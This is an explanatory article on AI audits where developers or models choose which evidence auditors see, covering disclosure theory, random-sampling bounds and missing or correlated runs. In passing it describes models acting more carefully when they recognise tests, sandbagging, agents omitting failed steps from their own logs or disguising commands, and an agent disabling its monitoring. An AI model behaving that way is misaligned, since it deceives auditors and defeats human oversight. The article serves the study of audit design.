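# Evaluations where the audited party chooses what the auditor gets to see

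## What it means for the audited party to choose the evidence

An outside auditor examines an artificial intelligence (AI) system on behalf of people who cannot examine it themselves, such as customers, insurers and regulators, but usually depends on the company being audited for evidence. In an invented example, a developer runs its new model through five thousand office tasks and records every run, and an auditor wants to know whether the model ever deletes files without permission. The developer sends ten authentic, complete records, none of which shows the model deleting anything. If the model in fact deletes files in half of its runs, ten records drawn at random would all be clean only about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001), but a developer who chooses the records can always send ten clean ones.

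The developer has practiced curation by choosing which true evidence the auditor gets to see. Nobody has lied to the auditor, but the auditor still knows almost nothing about the question.

### The basic terms

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. The auditor is the outside person or body that must reach the conclusion. The audited party is the one that is under examination and controls the evidence. It may be the developer, the model, or both.

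The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. To test one, somebody gives it a task and an environment, meaning the tools, files and simulated surroundings in which it works. A model that uses tools over many steps is an agent. The reasoning a model writes out while working towards an answer is its chain of thought. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "transcript" for the complete record of one attempt, including inputs, actions, outputs and reasoning. The guide distinguishes this from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may say at the end of its transcript that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

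Auditors also differ in how much access they have to the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can send the model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights (the numbers set by training) and the activations (the intermediate values computed for a given input), and can train the model further. Grey-box access falls between the two. "Outside-the-box" access covers code, training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

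### What there is to choose

The audited company can choose which model version the auditor examines. A company with one famous model has many others, and Brundage and colleagues list some of them: other checkpoints, internal research models, preview builds for partners, versions for single customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. They use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of examining the famous model, finding it well controlled, and concluding that the company's systems are well controlled, while a riskier one runs unexamined. A smaller version of the same error occurs when the auditor tests one checkpoint, the company releases a later one, and people credit the later one with the good result because it has the same product name.

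Even when the checkpoint is fixed, the environment around the model can change the risk. This environment includes the instructions the developer places before every conversation, the filters on inputs and outputs, the tools the model can use, and the rules that route a request to one model or another. If an auditor tests a staging copy with a strict filter and no outside tools, and then writes about "the product", the report describes a system that no customer uses. Black-box access makes this hard to notice. Casper and colleagues point out that it prevents the auditor from studying a filter separately from the model behind it, so a refusal that came from the filter looks like caution in the model. A developer who knows the test in advance can also change the model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

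Selected transcripts mislead mainly about how often an agent behaves in a given way. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, even on the same task, so a big enough store of transcripts is likely to hold both good runs and bad ones. Whoever picks the transcripts can make the store look spotless, and a hostile picker could make it look alarming. An auditor shown only good runs may wrongly conclude that bad ones never or hardly ever happen, when the selection carries no information about how often they do. A similar problem occurs in audits unrelated to AI. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which found that they had omitted several major violations. The analysis's author blamed this partly on managers, who had pre-screened the information and interviews that reached the auditors.

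A demonstration is a run that the developer stages or selects to show what a model can do. It is weak evidence of reliability because even an unreliable model can succeed once if it gets enough attempts. Anthropic's guide describes two scores for an agent that makes *k* attempts at a task: the chance that at least one succeeds, and the chance that all of them do. An agent that succeeds three times in four has a probability of 0.75³, or about 42%, of succeeding three times in a row. But an agent that succeeds only once in five has a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A developer who makes ten attempts and shows the best one has truthfully shown what the agent can do, but an auditor who takes that run as typical will overrate the agent. With dangerous abilities, the auditor may instead underrate the model. If the model fails to break into a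 computer during a demonstration, the auditor can report that it failed, but not that it is incapable, because better instructions or tools might have let it succeed.

The audited party may also influence when the audit happens, how much it covers and which question it answers. Brundage and colleagues write that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Raji and colleagues describe two cases from the market for hiring software. HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, commissioned an audit that covered the documentation of only one of its candidate assessments and included no independent evaluation of its data or models. Pymetrics helped to frame the questions in what its auditors called a "cooperative audit". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*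 (2026) records that OpenAI defined the dates in scope when outside researchers studied an attack by its agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. A correct answer to a narrow question can mislead readers who take it as the answer to a broad one, as when a favourable report on the security of a company's public interface reassures people about the place where it stores its weights.

### Two choosers

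A developer curates the evidence by selecting what to show and withholding the rest. Casper and colleagues described the norm in 2024 as in-house evaluation "with selective disclosure of methods and outcomes". According to Brundage and colleagues, outsiders who did get access typically worked under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely saw. Readers of their reports therefore had little way to tell what the company had held back.

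Models can also curate the evidence, even without planning to, if they behave differently under test than in use. A model may act more carefully when its surroundings look like a test, or it may perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. An agent that keeps its own log or writes its own summary can also leave out the steps that failed without stating anything false.

The distinction matters because preventing one kind of curation may do nothing to prevent the other. Suppose the developer in the invented case now lets the auditor draw at random from all five thousand records, and so has no influence over the sample. If the model recognised the office tasks as tests and left the files alone for that reason, all five thousand records are clean. The sample will represent those records accurately, but the auditor will still be wrong about what happens in a real office. Conversely,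 even if the model behaves the same everywhere, the developer can still mislead the auditor by discarding the bad runs.

### Forgery, accident and intent

Forging evidence is different from choosing which evidence to show, and the defences against forgery are much better developed. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade evidence by who could have altered it without detection. An agent's own account of what it did gets grade 0. Logs that the provider controls get grade 1, because the provider can edit them but the agent cannot. Grade 2 requires signed records with outside witnesses, so that later tampering can be detected. Grade 3 requires records from a protected computing environment that also guards against fabrication when the records are first made. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that "Integrity is not coverage", meaning that the scale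 does not measure what a record covers.

One illustration comes from a company that observed 3,413 public web addresses and stored a digest of what it read, which is a short fingerprint computed from the content. It had to exclude 82 addresses because the reading might have been partial. In 74 of those cases, the instrument had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit. A digest of such a reading is correct, and one could sign it and have it witnessed, but it is evidence about only the first eight megabytes.

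Logs have the same weakness. If each entry in a log is linked to the one before, deleting an entry breaks the chain, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an action nobody logged leaves no gap. It proposes routing every external action through a point that records the action before carrying it out. Brundage and colleagues call the general difficulty the completeness problem: an auditor has to confirm that nothing material is missing, and cannot do that by inspecting the available evidence alone.

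Models can falsify evidence as well as select it. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated from the Hugging Face attack, agents had disguised some of their commands as different ones, though only on a small scale. Signed records of each command defend against this, but they don't prevent anyone from withholding an authentic transcript.

The web-address case also shows that evidence can be selected unintentionally, since no one decided to hide the ends of those pages. Brundage and colleagues think that many problems in AI audits arise in a similar way, because it is easy to audit what is most legible instead of what carries the most risk, often without meaning to. For example, an engineer might hand over the tidy test setup because it works. The motive makes no difference to the auditor's inference, as a sample chosen for convenience can be as unrepresentative as one chosen to mislead.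 But it matters a good deal for the remedy, because a developer with nothing to hide will usually fix the problem when asked, whereas one determined to deceive calls for checks that do not rely on its word. Brundage and colleagues include this distinction in a scale of four assurance levels. Audits at the lower two may catch honest errors but are less likely to catch deliberate deception, and only the highest level is meant to rule it out. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the upper two not yet feasible.

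As a less demanding measure, Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every record supporting a conclusion state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what was left out and why. A dishonest party can still give false answers, but someone may later check them, whereas before the party only had to keep quiet.

### How the concern reached AI

*Outsider Oversight* brought much of this into the AI debate in 2022, drawing on audits in other industries. Raji and colleagues used the conventional division into first-party audits, in which a company examines itself, second-party audits, in which a contractual partner does so, and third-party audits, in which the examiner is ostensibly independent. They argued that a third-party audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" if the audited company selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and the access,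 and faces few consequences afterwards. All the audit systems they surveyed, in fields from finance to health care, gave auditors some route to confidential information. AI auditing had no such norm, and they named lack of access as its most significant vulnerability. Their evidence came from other fields and a handful of AI cases, so it establishes the danger but not how often it occurs.

Casper and colleagues made the technical case two years later. A black-box auditor can prove that a failure exists by finding an input that triggers it, but cannot try enough inputs to prove that none exists. For example, a black-box auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics can only collect conversations and look for pandering. An auditor with access to the model's internal representations can check whether they distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they do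 not, that is much stronger reassurance than finding no pandering in a sample of conversations. Casper and colleagues concluded that an audit report must state what access the auditor had, or readers cannot interpret it.

Later measurements partly support them. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to stand in for auditors and varied what each could see. Inside access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. It mattered less for estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people, where more queries and more computing power helped more. However, the substitution in that test was forgery, and the models were small classifiers the researchers trained themselves. Even access to every weight does not tell an auditor whether the developer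 supplied the right checkpoint.

Both of the earlier papers predate the access arrangements of 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR (2026) also treated an exercise at Anthropic as practice for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. The best audits therefore now go beyond black-box testing of public products. But an auditor who cannot check a company's full list of models still has to take its word for which one is the most capable.

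### The kinds of evidence

Economic models of disclosure show what a careful auditor can infer from evidence that an interested party chose, given assumptions about what the auditor already knows. Sampling theory quantifies what the auditor can infer from evidence chosen at random. Neither covers how people behave when they expect an inspection. Field studies and staged inspections in other industries can measure that behavior, although hospitals and factories are very different from language models.

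For AI, the published record shows which models, scores and demonstrations developers chose to present, but only occasionally what they left out. Experiments can show whether particular models act differently when they recognise a test. In an audit game, one team plants a fault in a model and a second team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Because the organisers know the answer, they can count how often auditors succeed with each kind of access. Auditors who have worked inside AI companies have reported what they received and what they thought was missing. Technical prototypes can show whether a developer could prove which model or which records an auditor examined. Contracts, standards and laws show what access anyone has promised to give.

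## Theory: how much evidence chosen by an interested party can prove

Suppose the auditor in the invented office case has received ten clean transcripts. They may come from a safe model, which deletes files without permission in 1% of its runs, or from an unsafe one, which does so in 10%. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favors one hypothesis over another. Here it is the probability of getting ten clean transcripts if the model is safe, divided by the probability if it is unsafe. A ratio of 1 means that the transcripts are equally likely under both hypotheses, so they should not change the auditor's view of which is true.

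If the developer picks the ten from its 5,000 recorded runs, the ratio is about 1, because it would have roughly 4,950 clean runs to choose from with a safe model and roughly 4,500 with an unsafe one. If the auditor draws the ten at random and all are clean, the ratio is about 2.6, and an auditor who began at even odds should be 72% sure that the model is safe. With fifty clean random draws, the ratio is about 117 and the same auditor should be more than 99% sure.

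| How the auditor got the clean transcripts | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer picks 10 from 5,000 | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Developer makes 12 runs and may drop 2 | 0.9998 | 0.889 | 1.12 |
| Developer makes 11 runs and may drop 1 | 0.995 | 0.697 | 1.43 |
| Auditor draws 10 at random | 0.904 | 0.349 | 2.6 |
| Auditor draws 50 at random | 0.605 | 0.0052 | 117 |

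The middle rows show how little freedom the developer needs. Permission to drop a single run out of eleven removes most of the value of the evidence, and an engineer could easily drop one run because "the server was slow that day". (All these figures assume that runs are independent and that the model acts the same in tests as in use.)

Evidence chosen by the developer can still prove something if the auditor asks for enough of it and knows how many runs the developer made. Suppose that in 5,000 runs, a safe model will almost certainly produce at least 4,800 clean transcripts and an unsafe one almost certainly won't. An auditor who demands 4,800 clean transcripts can then let the developer choose which ones to submit. But if the auditor doesn't know the number of runs, the developer of an unsafe model could meet the demand by making about 5,350 runs and reporting only 5,000.

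### Why silence should count as bad news

An auditor can also draw conclusions from what the developer leaves out. The economist Sanford Grossman argued in 1981 that a sensible audience can get all the information without any power to compel disclosure. Milgrom (1981) argued the same in *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose each developer privately knows its model's safety score, a whole number from 1 to 5, with every score equally likely. Customers pay according to the score they expect. If all the developers kept quiet, customers would expect the average, 3. Developers with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by publishing. Once they publish, the developers still silent have scores of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so those with a 3 publish too. The average then falls to 1.5, so developers with a 2 publish as well. Only developers with a 1 stay silent, and customers can infer their score from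 their silence. Economists call this unravelling.

Milgrom proves the same result without going step by step. Any seller can reveal everything, so in equilibrium buyers don't underrate any seller. Rational buyers are right on average, so they could overrate some sellers only if they underrated others. They therefore overrate no one, and sellers gain nothing by concealing information.

If this argument held for AI audits, curation would hardly matter. It needs a good many assumptions, though:

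- The developer cannot forge the score. It may withhold it or be vague ("at least 2"), but whatever it reports is true.
- Disclosure costs nothing.
- Customers know that the developer has a score, so they can recognise withholding. In Milgrom's version they can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."
- Every developer wants to look as good as possible, and customers know this.
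- Customers can take in everything that the developer might show them.
- Customers draw the sceptical conclusion, and developers expect them to.

Milgrom himself relaxed the assumption about attention by considering a seller with *N* pieces of data and a buyer who can absorb only *k* of them. In one equilibrium, the seller always shows the *k* best, and the buyer assumes that each hidden item is no better than the worst item shown. That assumption can be quite informative when results are graded. If a developer shows its ten best scores out of a known fifty and the tenth is 62, the other forty are all 62 or lower. But if each transcript simply passes or fails and the ten shown are all clean, the assumption gives the auditor almost no information, because no transcript can be better than clean. Even a fully sceptical auditor who can read only ten transcripts, and lets the developer choose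 them, is then back at a ratio of 1.

Disclosure is also rarely free. A developer may have to spend staff time removing customer data, or reveal how it trains its models, so its silence could mean either that the result was bad or that publishing it was too costly. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when disclosure is costly, each informed party tends to reveal less if it expects others to reveal more. An extra informant or better outside information can therefore leave the audience worse off. When concealment is costly instead, each party tends to reveal more if it expects others to do so, and this problem disappears. That is a reason to make withholding costly, not only to add more informants.

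### When the evidence might not exist

The result depends most on the assumption that the audience knows the evidence exists. Milgrom noted that a model could instead make the number of pieces of data random and impossible to verify, but he did not pursue the idea. The accounting theorist Ronald Dye did so in 1985, with a model of company managers who may or may not have received any news.

Suppose that safety scores now run evenly from 0 to 100, that only half of developers have tested their models, and that the rest cannot prove they have no result. When a developer publishes nothing, customers cannot tell whether it has no score or is hiding a low one. They value its model at the average across both groups, where the untested models are worth 50 on average. A developer with a score publishes it only if it is higher than this value. Together, these conditions put the value at about 41.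 Developers with scores below 41 therefore publish nothing, and customers treat a model that scored 5 as if it had scored about 41.

As more developers test their models, the range of scores they withhold shrinks surprisingly slowly. If 90% of developers have a result, those with scores below about 24 still withhold them, and at 99% those with scores below about 9 do. In the 90% case, roughly two-thirds of the silent developers are concealing a bad score, and customers know this but can't tell which ones. This also hurts the untested developers, because customers value their models at 24 when they average 50.

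AI developers can use this excuse freely, because nobody outside knows which tests they ran. Statements such as "We have not evaluated that" or "that run crashed before it finished" may be true. Better scepticism will not fix this, since the customers in the example already reason perfectly. It would help to know what evidence exists and why any is missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every record state what its maker left out and why. A rule that the test must take place would also help, because it removes the innocent explanation for having no result.

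### When the audited party designs the test

In the cases so far, the developer chooses among existing results. It may instead choose the test and then publish whatever result comes out. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed how much this can sway a fully rational audience that knows exactly what the developer is doing.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%, so with no evidence the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict only the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can raise convictions to 60% of defendants by choosing an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The law requires the prosecutor to report the outcome, and the prosecutor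 does.

The investigation points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty (0.3/0.6), which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the judge convicts 60% of all defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent. The judge makes no mistake in reasoning, because rational updating requires only that the judge's beliefs average out to the starting 30%. They do, since the judge puts the probability of guilt at zero in 40% of cases and at one half in the other 60%.

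The judge also gains nothing from the investigation. Acquitting everybody gives the right verdict in 70% of cases. With the prosecutor's evidence, the judge is right about all of the 40% acquitted and half of the 60% convicted, which again comes to 70%.

The same reasoning applies when a developer takes the prosecutor's place and a regulator takes the judge's. If 30% of models are safe and the regulator approves any model that is at least 50% likely to be safe, the test that wins the developer the most approvals passes every safe model and three in seven unsafe ones. The developer could build such a test from tasks that elicit unsafe behaviour from only some of the unsafe models. The test can look fair because it never fails a safe model and the developer publishes every result. Publishing everything would have solved the problem with the ten transcripts, but it doesn't help here. The auditor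 needs to know how often an unsafe model would pass, and should preferably have a say in the test's design.

A stricter standard helps too. If the regulator requires 90% confidence that a model is safe, the developer can win approval in at most a third of cases (0.3/0.9), and its test can pass no more than about 5% of unsafe models. This protects a regulator who knows the test's pass rates. But if the regulator believes the test catches every unsafe model when it actually passes three in seven of them, the regulator will treat each pass as proof of safety, and half the models that pass will be unsafe.

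Kamenica and Gentzkow's main assumption is that the sender commits to a test, the receiver knows what the test is, and the sender cannot distort or conceal the result. They point to clinical trials, which researchers must register before enrolling anybody if they want to publish in the major medical journals. An AI developer that can quietly rerun a test has made no such commitment. Their result still sets an upper limit, because they prove that a sender without commitment can gain no more than one with it. So 60% is the most that any scheme of messages could get from this judge. The limit assumes a rational receiver, so a developer facing a credulous one could exceed it.

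The original example also assumes that the prosecutor knows the judge's starting belief exactly. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops this assumption and considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, that record fits a true rate of guilt anywhere from about 20% to about 70%, depending on how conclusive past evidence was. A developer that sees only how often an auditor approves models has a similar problem, but it can still look for a test that works reasonably well across the whole range of possible starting beliefs. An auditor that keeps its starting beliefs private therefore makes persuasion harder but doesn't prevent it.

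### When a chosen sample beats a random one

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) found in *Strategic Sample Selection* that an auditor should sometimes prefer a chosen sample to a random one of the same size, contrary to what the discussion so far suggests.

In a simple example, a developer reports one benchmark score, which equals the model's true quality plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. True quality is 0 for unsafe models and 1 for safe ones. If the score comes from a single run, an auditor who tolerates approving 5% of unsafe models must set the bar at 1.64 and will wrongly reject 74% of safe models. If the developer instead reports the best of ten runs and the auditor knows this, the auditor must raise the bar to 2.57 to keep wrongful approvals at 5%, and wrongful rejections fall to about 55%.

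Selection helps here because the best of ten normal draws varies much less than a single draw, so the auditor can estimate true quality more precisely. The best of ten has a standard deviation of about 0.59, compared with 1 for a single draw, because the top of a bell curve thins out so quickly. It is also about 1.5 higher on average than a single draw, but the auditor can allow for that.

With other kinds of noise, the effect vanishes or reverses. In a working version of the paper, Di Tillio and colleagues (2018) put the boundary at the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a heavier upper tail. If the noise is Gumbel, taking the best of *k* attempts shifts the distribution of scores up by the logarithm of *k* without changing its shape, so an auditor who subtracts the shift learns exactly as much as from a random draw. If the noise is exponential, which has a longer upper tail, the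 best of several draws varies more than a single draw, and selection hurts the auditor.

When noise adds to true quality, whether a larger pool helps the evaluator depends on the ratio *f*/*F*, where *F*(*x*) is the probability that the noise is at most *x* and *f*(*x*) is its density at *x*. A larger pool helps if the logarithm of this ratio is a concave function of *x*, as it is for normal noise. It does harm if the logarithm is convex and the noise has no upper limit.

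This finding does not justify cherry-picking, because it compares cases in which the auditor sees the same number of results. In the example above, an auditor who saw all ten scores could average them and wrongly reject only about 6% of safe models, compared with 55% when seeing only the best score. The condition also excludes pass-or-fail results, as Di Tillio and colleagues note of binary noise, so the ten clean transcripts remain as uninformative as before. If the noise is normally distributed and a developer publishes only the scores above a cut-off, rather than its best, the evaluator is worse off than with random data, even if the evaluator knows the cut-off.

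The result depends above all on the auditor knowing how many attempts the developer made. If the auditor in the example thinks the score came from a single run and keeps the bar at 1.64, about 40% of unsafe models will clear it. Di Tillio and colleagues compute a case with normal noise in which the developer is equally likely to have made one attempt or two. The auditor does worse than if it knew which, but often still better than with a random draw, unless it was strongly inclined to approve from the start. Even an auditor who suspects nothing can gain from mild selection if it was strongly inclined to reject, because the inflated scores offset some of its excess caution.

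Developers do not always benefit from selection either. With Gumbel noise, an auditor who expects ten attempts discounts the score for ten, so a developer that makes only one attempt looks worse than it is. Each developer therefore pays for the extra attempts and ends up with the same chance of approval as before. It would prefer to run the benchmark once if it could prove that it had done so.

The paper also gives a reason to tolerate selection. Producing evidence costs money, and a researcher who expects no benefit may refuse to produce any. Di Tillio and colleagues construct a case in which the researcher declines to take part if it must report everything, but agrees if it may collect two observations and report the better one. The evaluator does better by allowing this than by requiring full reporting and getting no evidence. This matters for AI, where much of the access is voluntary,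 but the argument no longer holds where a law or a customer can require the developer to take part.

### How people respond to withheld information

All of these models assume that receivers work out what silence means. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in the laboratory with a simple game much like the one about safety scores. A sender held private information and could disclose or withhold it. A receiver then acted after seeing what, if anything, the sender had disclosed. The experimenters also asked both players what they believed, which let them separate poor reasoning from poor choices.

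The unravelling argument predicts that senders will disclose practically everything. In the experiment, they disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not seen. Their stated beliefs showed the same error as their actions, so they had overestimated the hidden information rather than recognised the danger and ignored it.

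The senders, by contrast, had accurate expectations on average of what receivers would do, and how much they withheld closely followed those expectations. In the example with scores from 1 to 5, suppose that customers are not sceptical enough and treat silence as a 2 when they should treat it as a 1. A developer with a score of 1 now gains by staying silent, and one with a 2 has no reason to speak. Two-fifths of developers can therefore stay silent without losing by it, whereas in theory only those with a 1 would be indifferent.

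Jin and colleagues found the problem when players did not get repeated feedback, which seems important for audits. A player who repeatedly finds out what was withheld can learn to distrust silence. An auditor who receives ten of 5,000 transcripts may never see the rest, or may hear about them years later, after an accident. Professional auditors are presumably warier than laboratory participants, but their task is much harder, because the participants knew there was something to disclose and auditors may not.

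### Putting a price on omission

Recent models of auditing let the auditor check claims and punish false ones, which most of the work above does not. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) study applicants who can inflate their records to get past an automated decision such as a loan approval. In their worked example, faking a statement of assets costs the applicant 0.2, earning a real credential costs 0.6, and being caught costs 2. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. At 40% detection, it is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The detection rate and penalty affect this choice only through their product, so rare checks with heavy penalties can deter faking as effectively as frequent checks with light ones.

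Both this work and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) study false reports, and neither deals with AI developers. A developer that sends ten authentic transcripts has reported nothing false, so its expected penalty is zero however often the auditor checks. The models start to apply once the auditor requires a signed statement that the developer made the 5,000 runs it lists and no others, because omitting a run then makes the statement false. A single unlisted run is enough to prove this, so the auditor can deter omissions by occasionally searching for missing runs, without reconstructing the full list.

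How severe the penalty should be depends on whether the auditor can make mistakes. Das and colleagues find that higher penalties and cheaper audits can only help the auditor, but in their model an audit never punishes somebody who told the truth. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti allow for false accusations and conclude that the best amount of auditing is the least that deters cheating. They also find that an institution that does not bear the harm of false accusations will prefer severe penalties and little checking, while society would do better with milder penalties and more checking. Allowing for false accusations seems more realistic for AI audits. A crashed logging server or a dishonest engineer can cause runs to go missing, and an auditor who makes few checks will have trouble telling which happened.

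## Theory: what random sampling guarantees and when it fails

When an auditor draws transcripts at random from a complete list, the developer no longer chooses the evidence. In the office case, fifty clean random draws strongly favoured a failure rate of 1% over one of 10%, but an auditor rarely has just two candidate rates to compare. A more useful result is an upper bound on the failure rate that holds whatever the true rate is.

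### How many clean draws are enough

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of its runs. One random draw is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out failure rates above 5% at 95% confidence, the auditor needs enough draws that a model with a 5% failure rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The minimum is 59 draws, since 0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. Ruling out rates above 1% takes 299 draws. In general, *n* clean draws rule out failure rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at the same confidence, which is close to 3/*n*.

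The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of runs. An auditor who draws without repeats from the developer's 5,000 runs needs 290 clean transcripts instead of 299, and with five million runs the auditor needs 299.

The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above the limit has less than a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that a model that passed is below the limit. Good models can also fail the test, since a model that fails in only 1% of its runs has a 45% chance of showing at least one failure in 59 draws. An auditor can make this less likely by allowing one failure, but must then draw 93 transcripts to rule out a 5% failure rate, or 473 to rule out 1%.

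The auditor has to fix these numbers in advance and count every attempt. A model that fails 5% of the time passes the 59-draw test about once in twenty tries, so a developer that can take the test fourteen times has an even chance of passing at least once. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) simulates systems, some with failure rates exactly at the limit, that go through 24 audits in a row. When the auditor repeated the same test, at least one bad system passed in 23% of the simulated sequences. Halving the permitted error at each retake cut this to about 1%, but the share of acceptable systems that passed fell from 94% to 21%.

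### Rare but grave behaviour

Random draws are a poor way to look for something that almost never happens.

| Failure rate | Clean draws needed to rule it out | Chance that 299 draws include a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 0.03% |

A failure rate of one in 10,000 runs would be excellent for formatting errors, but not for an agent switching off its own monitoring. If the agent does a million tasks a day, that rate means a hundred incidents a day, and an auditor who reads 299 transcripts will probably see none of them.

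The same problem arises when failures are common in a rare situation. deVadoss considers a system that fails in 15% of cases for 1% of its users and in 2% of cases for everyone else. A random audit of 400 cases, with a failure limit of 5%, passes this system 85% of the time. Passing is correct for the system as a whole, which fails in about 2.1% of cases, but only about four of the 400 cases come from the badly served group. A separate guarantee for that group requires 312 of its cases, which means drawing 31,200 cases if the auditor samples from all users alike. An auditor who can identify the group's cases in advance can draw the 312 directly.

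Targeted search extends this idea to behaviour that nobody has sorted into groups. Suppose that 100 of a million runs are dangerous, and that a filter for suspicious commands flags 2,000 runs, including 80 of the dangerous ones. One in 25 flagged runs is dangerous, so 74 random draws from them have a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous run. Drawing from all million runs would take about 30,000 draws to reach the same chance. But if all 74 are clean, the auditor has learned only about runs that the filter flags. A developer who knows the filter can also make sure it flags nothing, so the auditor still needs some random draws from the rest.

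*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends a reviewer every output with a low confidence score, along with a small random share of the others. If the random share is 5%, each error found in it represents about twenty. The method uses this estimate to adjust the confidence cut-off so that the share of errors escaping review stays near a chosen target. The guarantee holds however bad the confidence scores are, which is useful when the audited party supplies them, though bad scores may mean more reviewing. It assumes that the reviewer catches every error and that nobody can predict the random draws.

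The guarantee also weakens when errors are rare. The expected share of errors that escape can differ from the target by up to (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors, where γ is the random share and η sets how far the cut-off moves after each error. With γ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, the margin is 3 percentage points if 1,000 errors are expected. The guarantee is meaningless if only 30 are expected, because the margin is then 100 points.

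### Runs that are missing from the list

These bounds apply only to the sampling frame, the list from which the auditor draws. Suppose that 5% of runs are missing from it and that the auditor finds no failures in 299 transcripts drawn from the rest. The bound on the failure rate among the listed runs is then 1%, but every missing run could be a failure, so the overall rate could be as high as 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 1% = 5.95%.

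This worst case is plausible because runs that crash, or that an engineer deletes because they are embarrassing, are unlikely to be typical. If a model fails in 5% of its runs and the developer leaves out exactly those, neither the list nor any sample from it will contain a failure. Drawing more samples doesn't help much. Even an auditor who reads every transcript on the list and knows that 5% of runs are missing can conclude only that the overall failure rate is at most 5%. An auditor who doesn't know how many runs are missing can't set any upper limit on the rate.

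It is better to spend some effort checking the list itself. Suppose the developer's computing bills record every run, though not what happened in it. The auditor can pick 299 runs at random from the bills and check whether each is on the developer's list. If they all are, at most 1% of runs are missing, at 95% confidence. Together with 299 clean transcripts, this lowers the ceiling from 5.95% to 1.99%. The confidence also falls, but to no lower than 90%, because either sample could be misleading.

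A list can also be complete and still have the wrong proportions. Suppose a model fails in 1% of ordinary office tasks and 20% of tasks that need administrator rights. If the developer declares that 5% of tasks need administrator rights, an audit with that mix will find a failure rate of about 2%. If the true share is 40%, customers will see a failure rate of 8.6%.

deVadoss studies a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the declared mix and the mix in real traffic. In 500 simulated cases, 421 had a true failure rate above the limit. With no penalty, developers who shaded the mix got those systems certified 46% of the time, compared with 0.2% when they declared it honestly. A penalty weight of ten times the value of certification brought the figure back to 0.2%. No finite penalty makes perfect honesty the best policy in general, because a tiny distortion costs the developer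 almost nothing, but a large enough penalty keeps the hidden failures few. The scheme only works if somebody other than the developer can observe the real traffic.

### Transcripts that resemble one another

The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ assumes that the transcripts are independent, but often they aren't. An agent may split one job among ten copies of itself, each with its own transcript. If the job contains no temptation to delete files, all ten transcripts will be clean for the same reason, and the auditor should count them as closer to one observation than ten.

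Survey statisticians have a standard correction for correlated samples. If the sample contains *m* transcripts from each episode and the correlation between outcomes within an episode is ρ, then *n* transcripts give about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. The table applies this correction to 300 clean transcripts, ten from each of 30 episodes.

| Correlation within an episode | Effective sample size | Ceiling on the failure rate |
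|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

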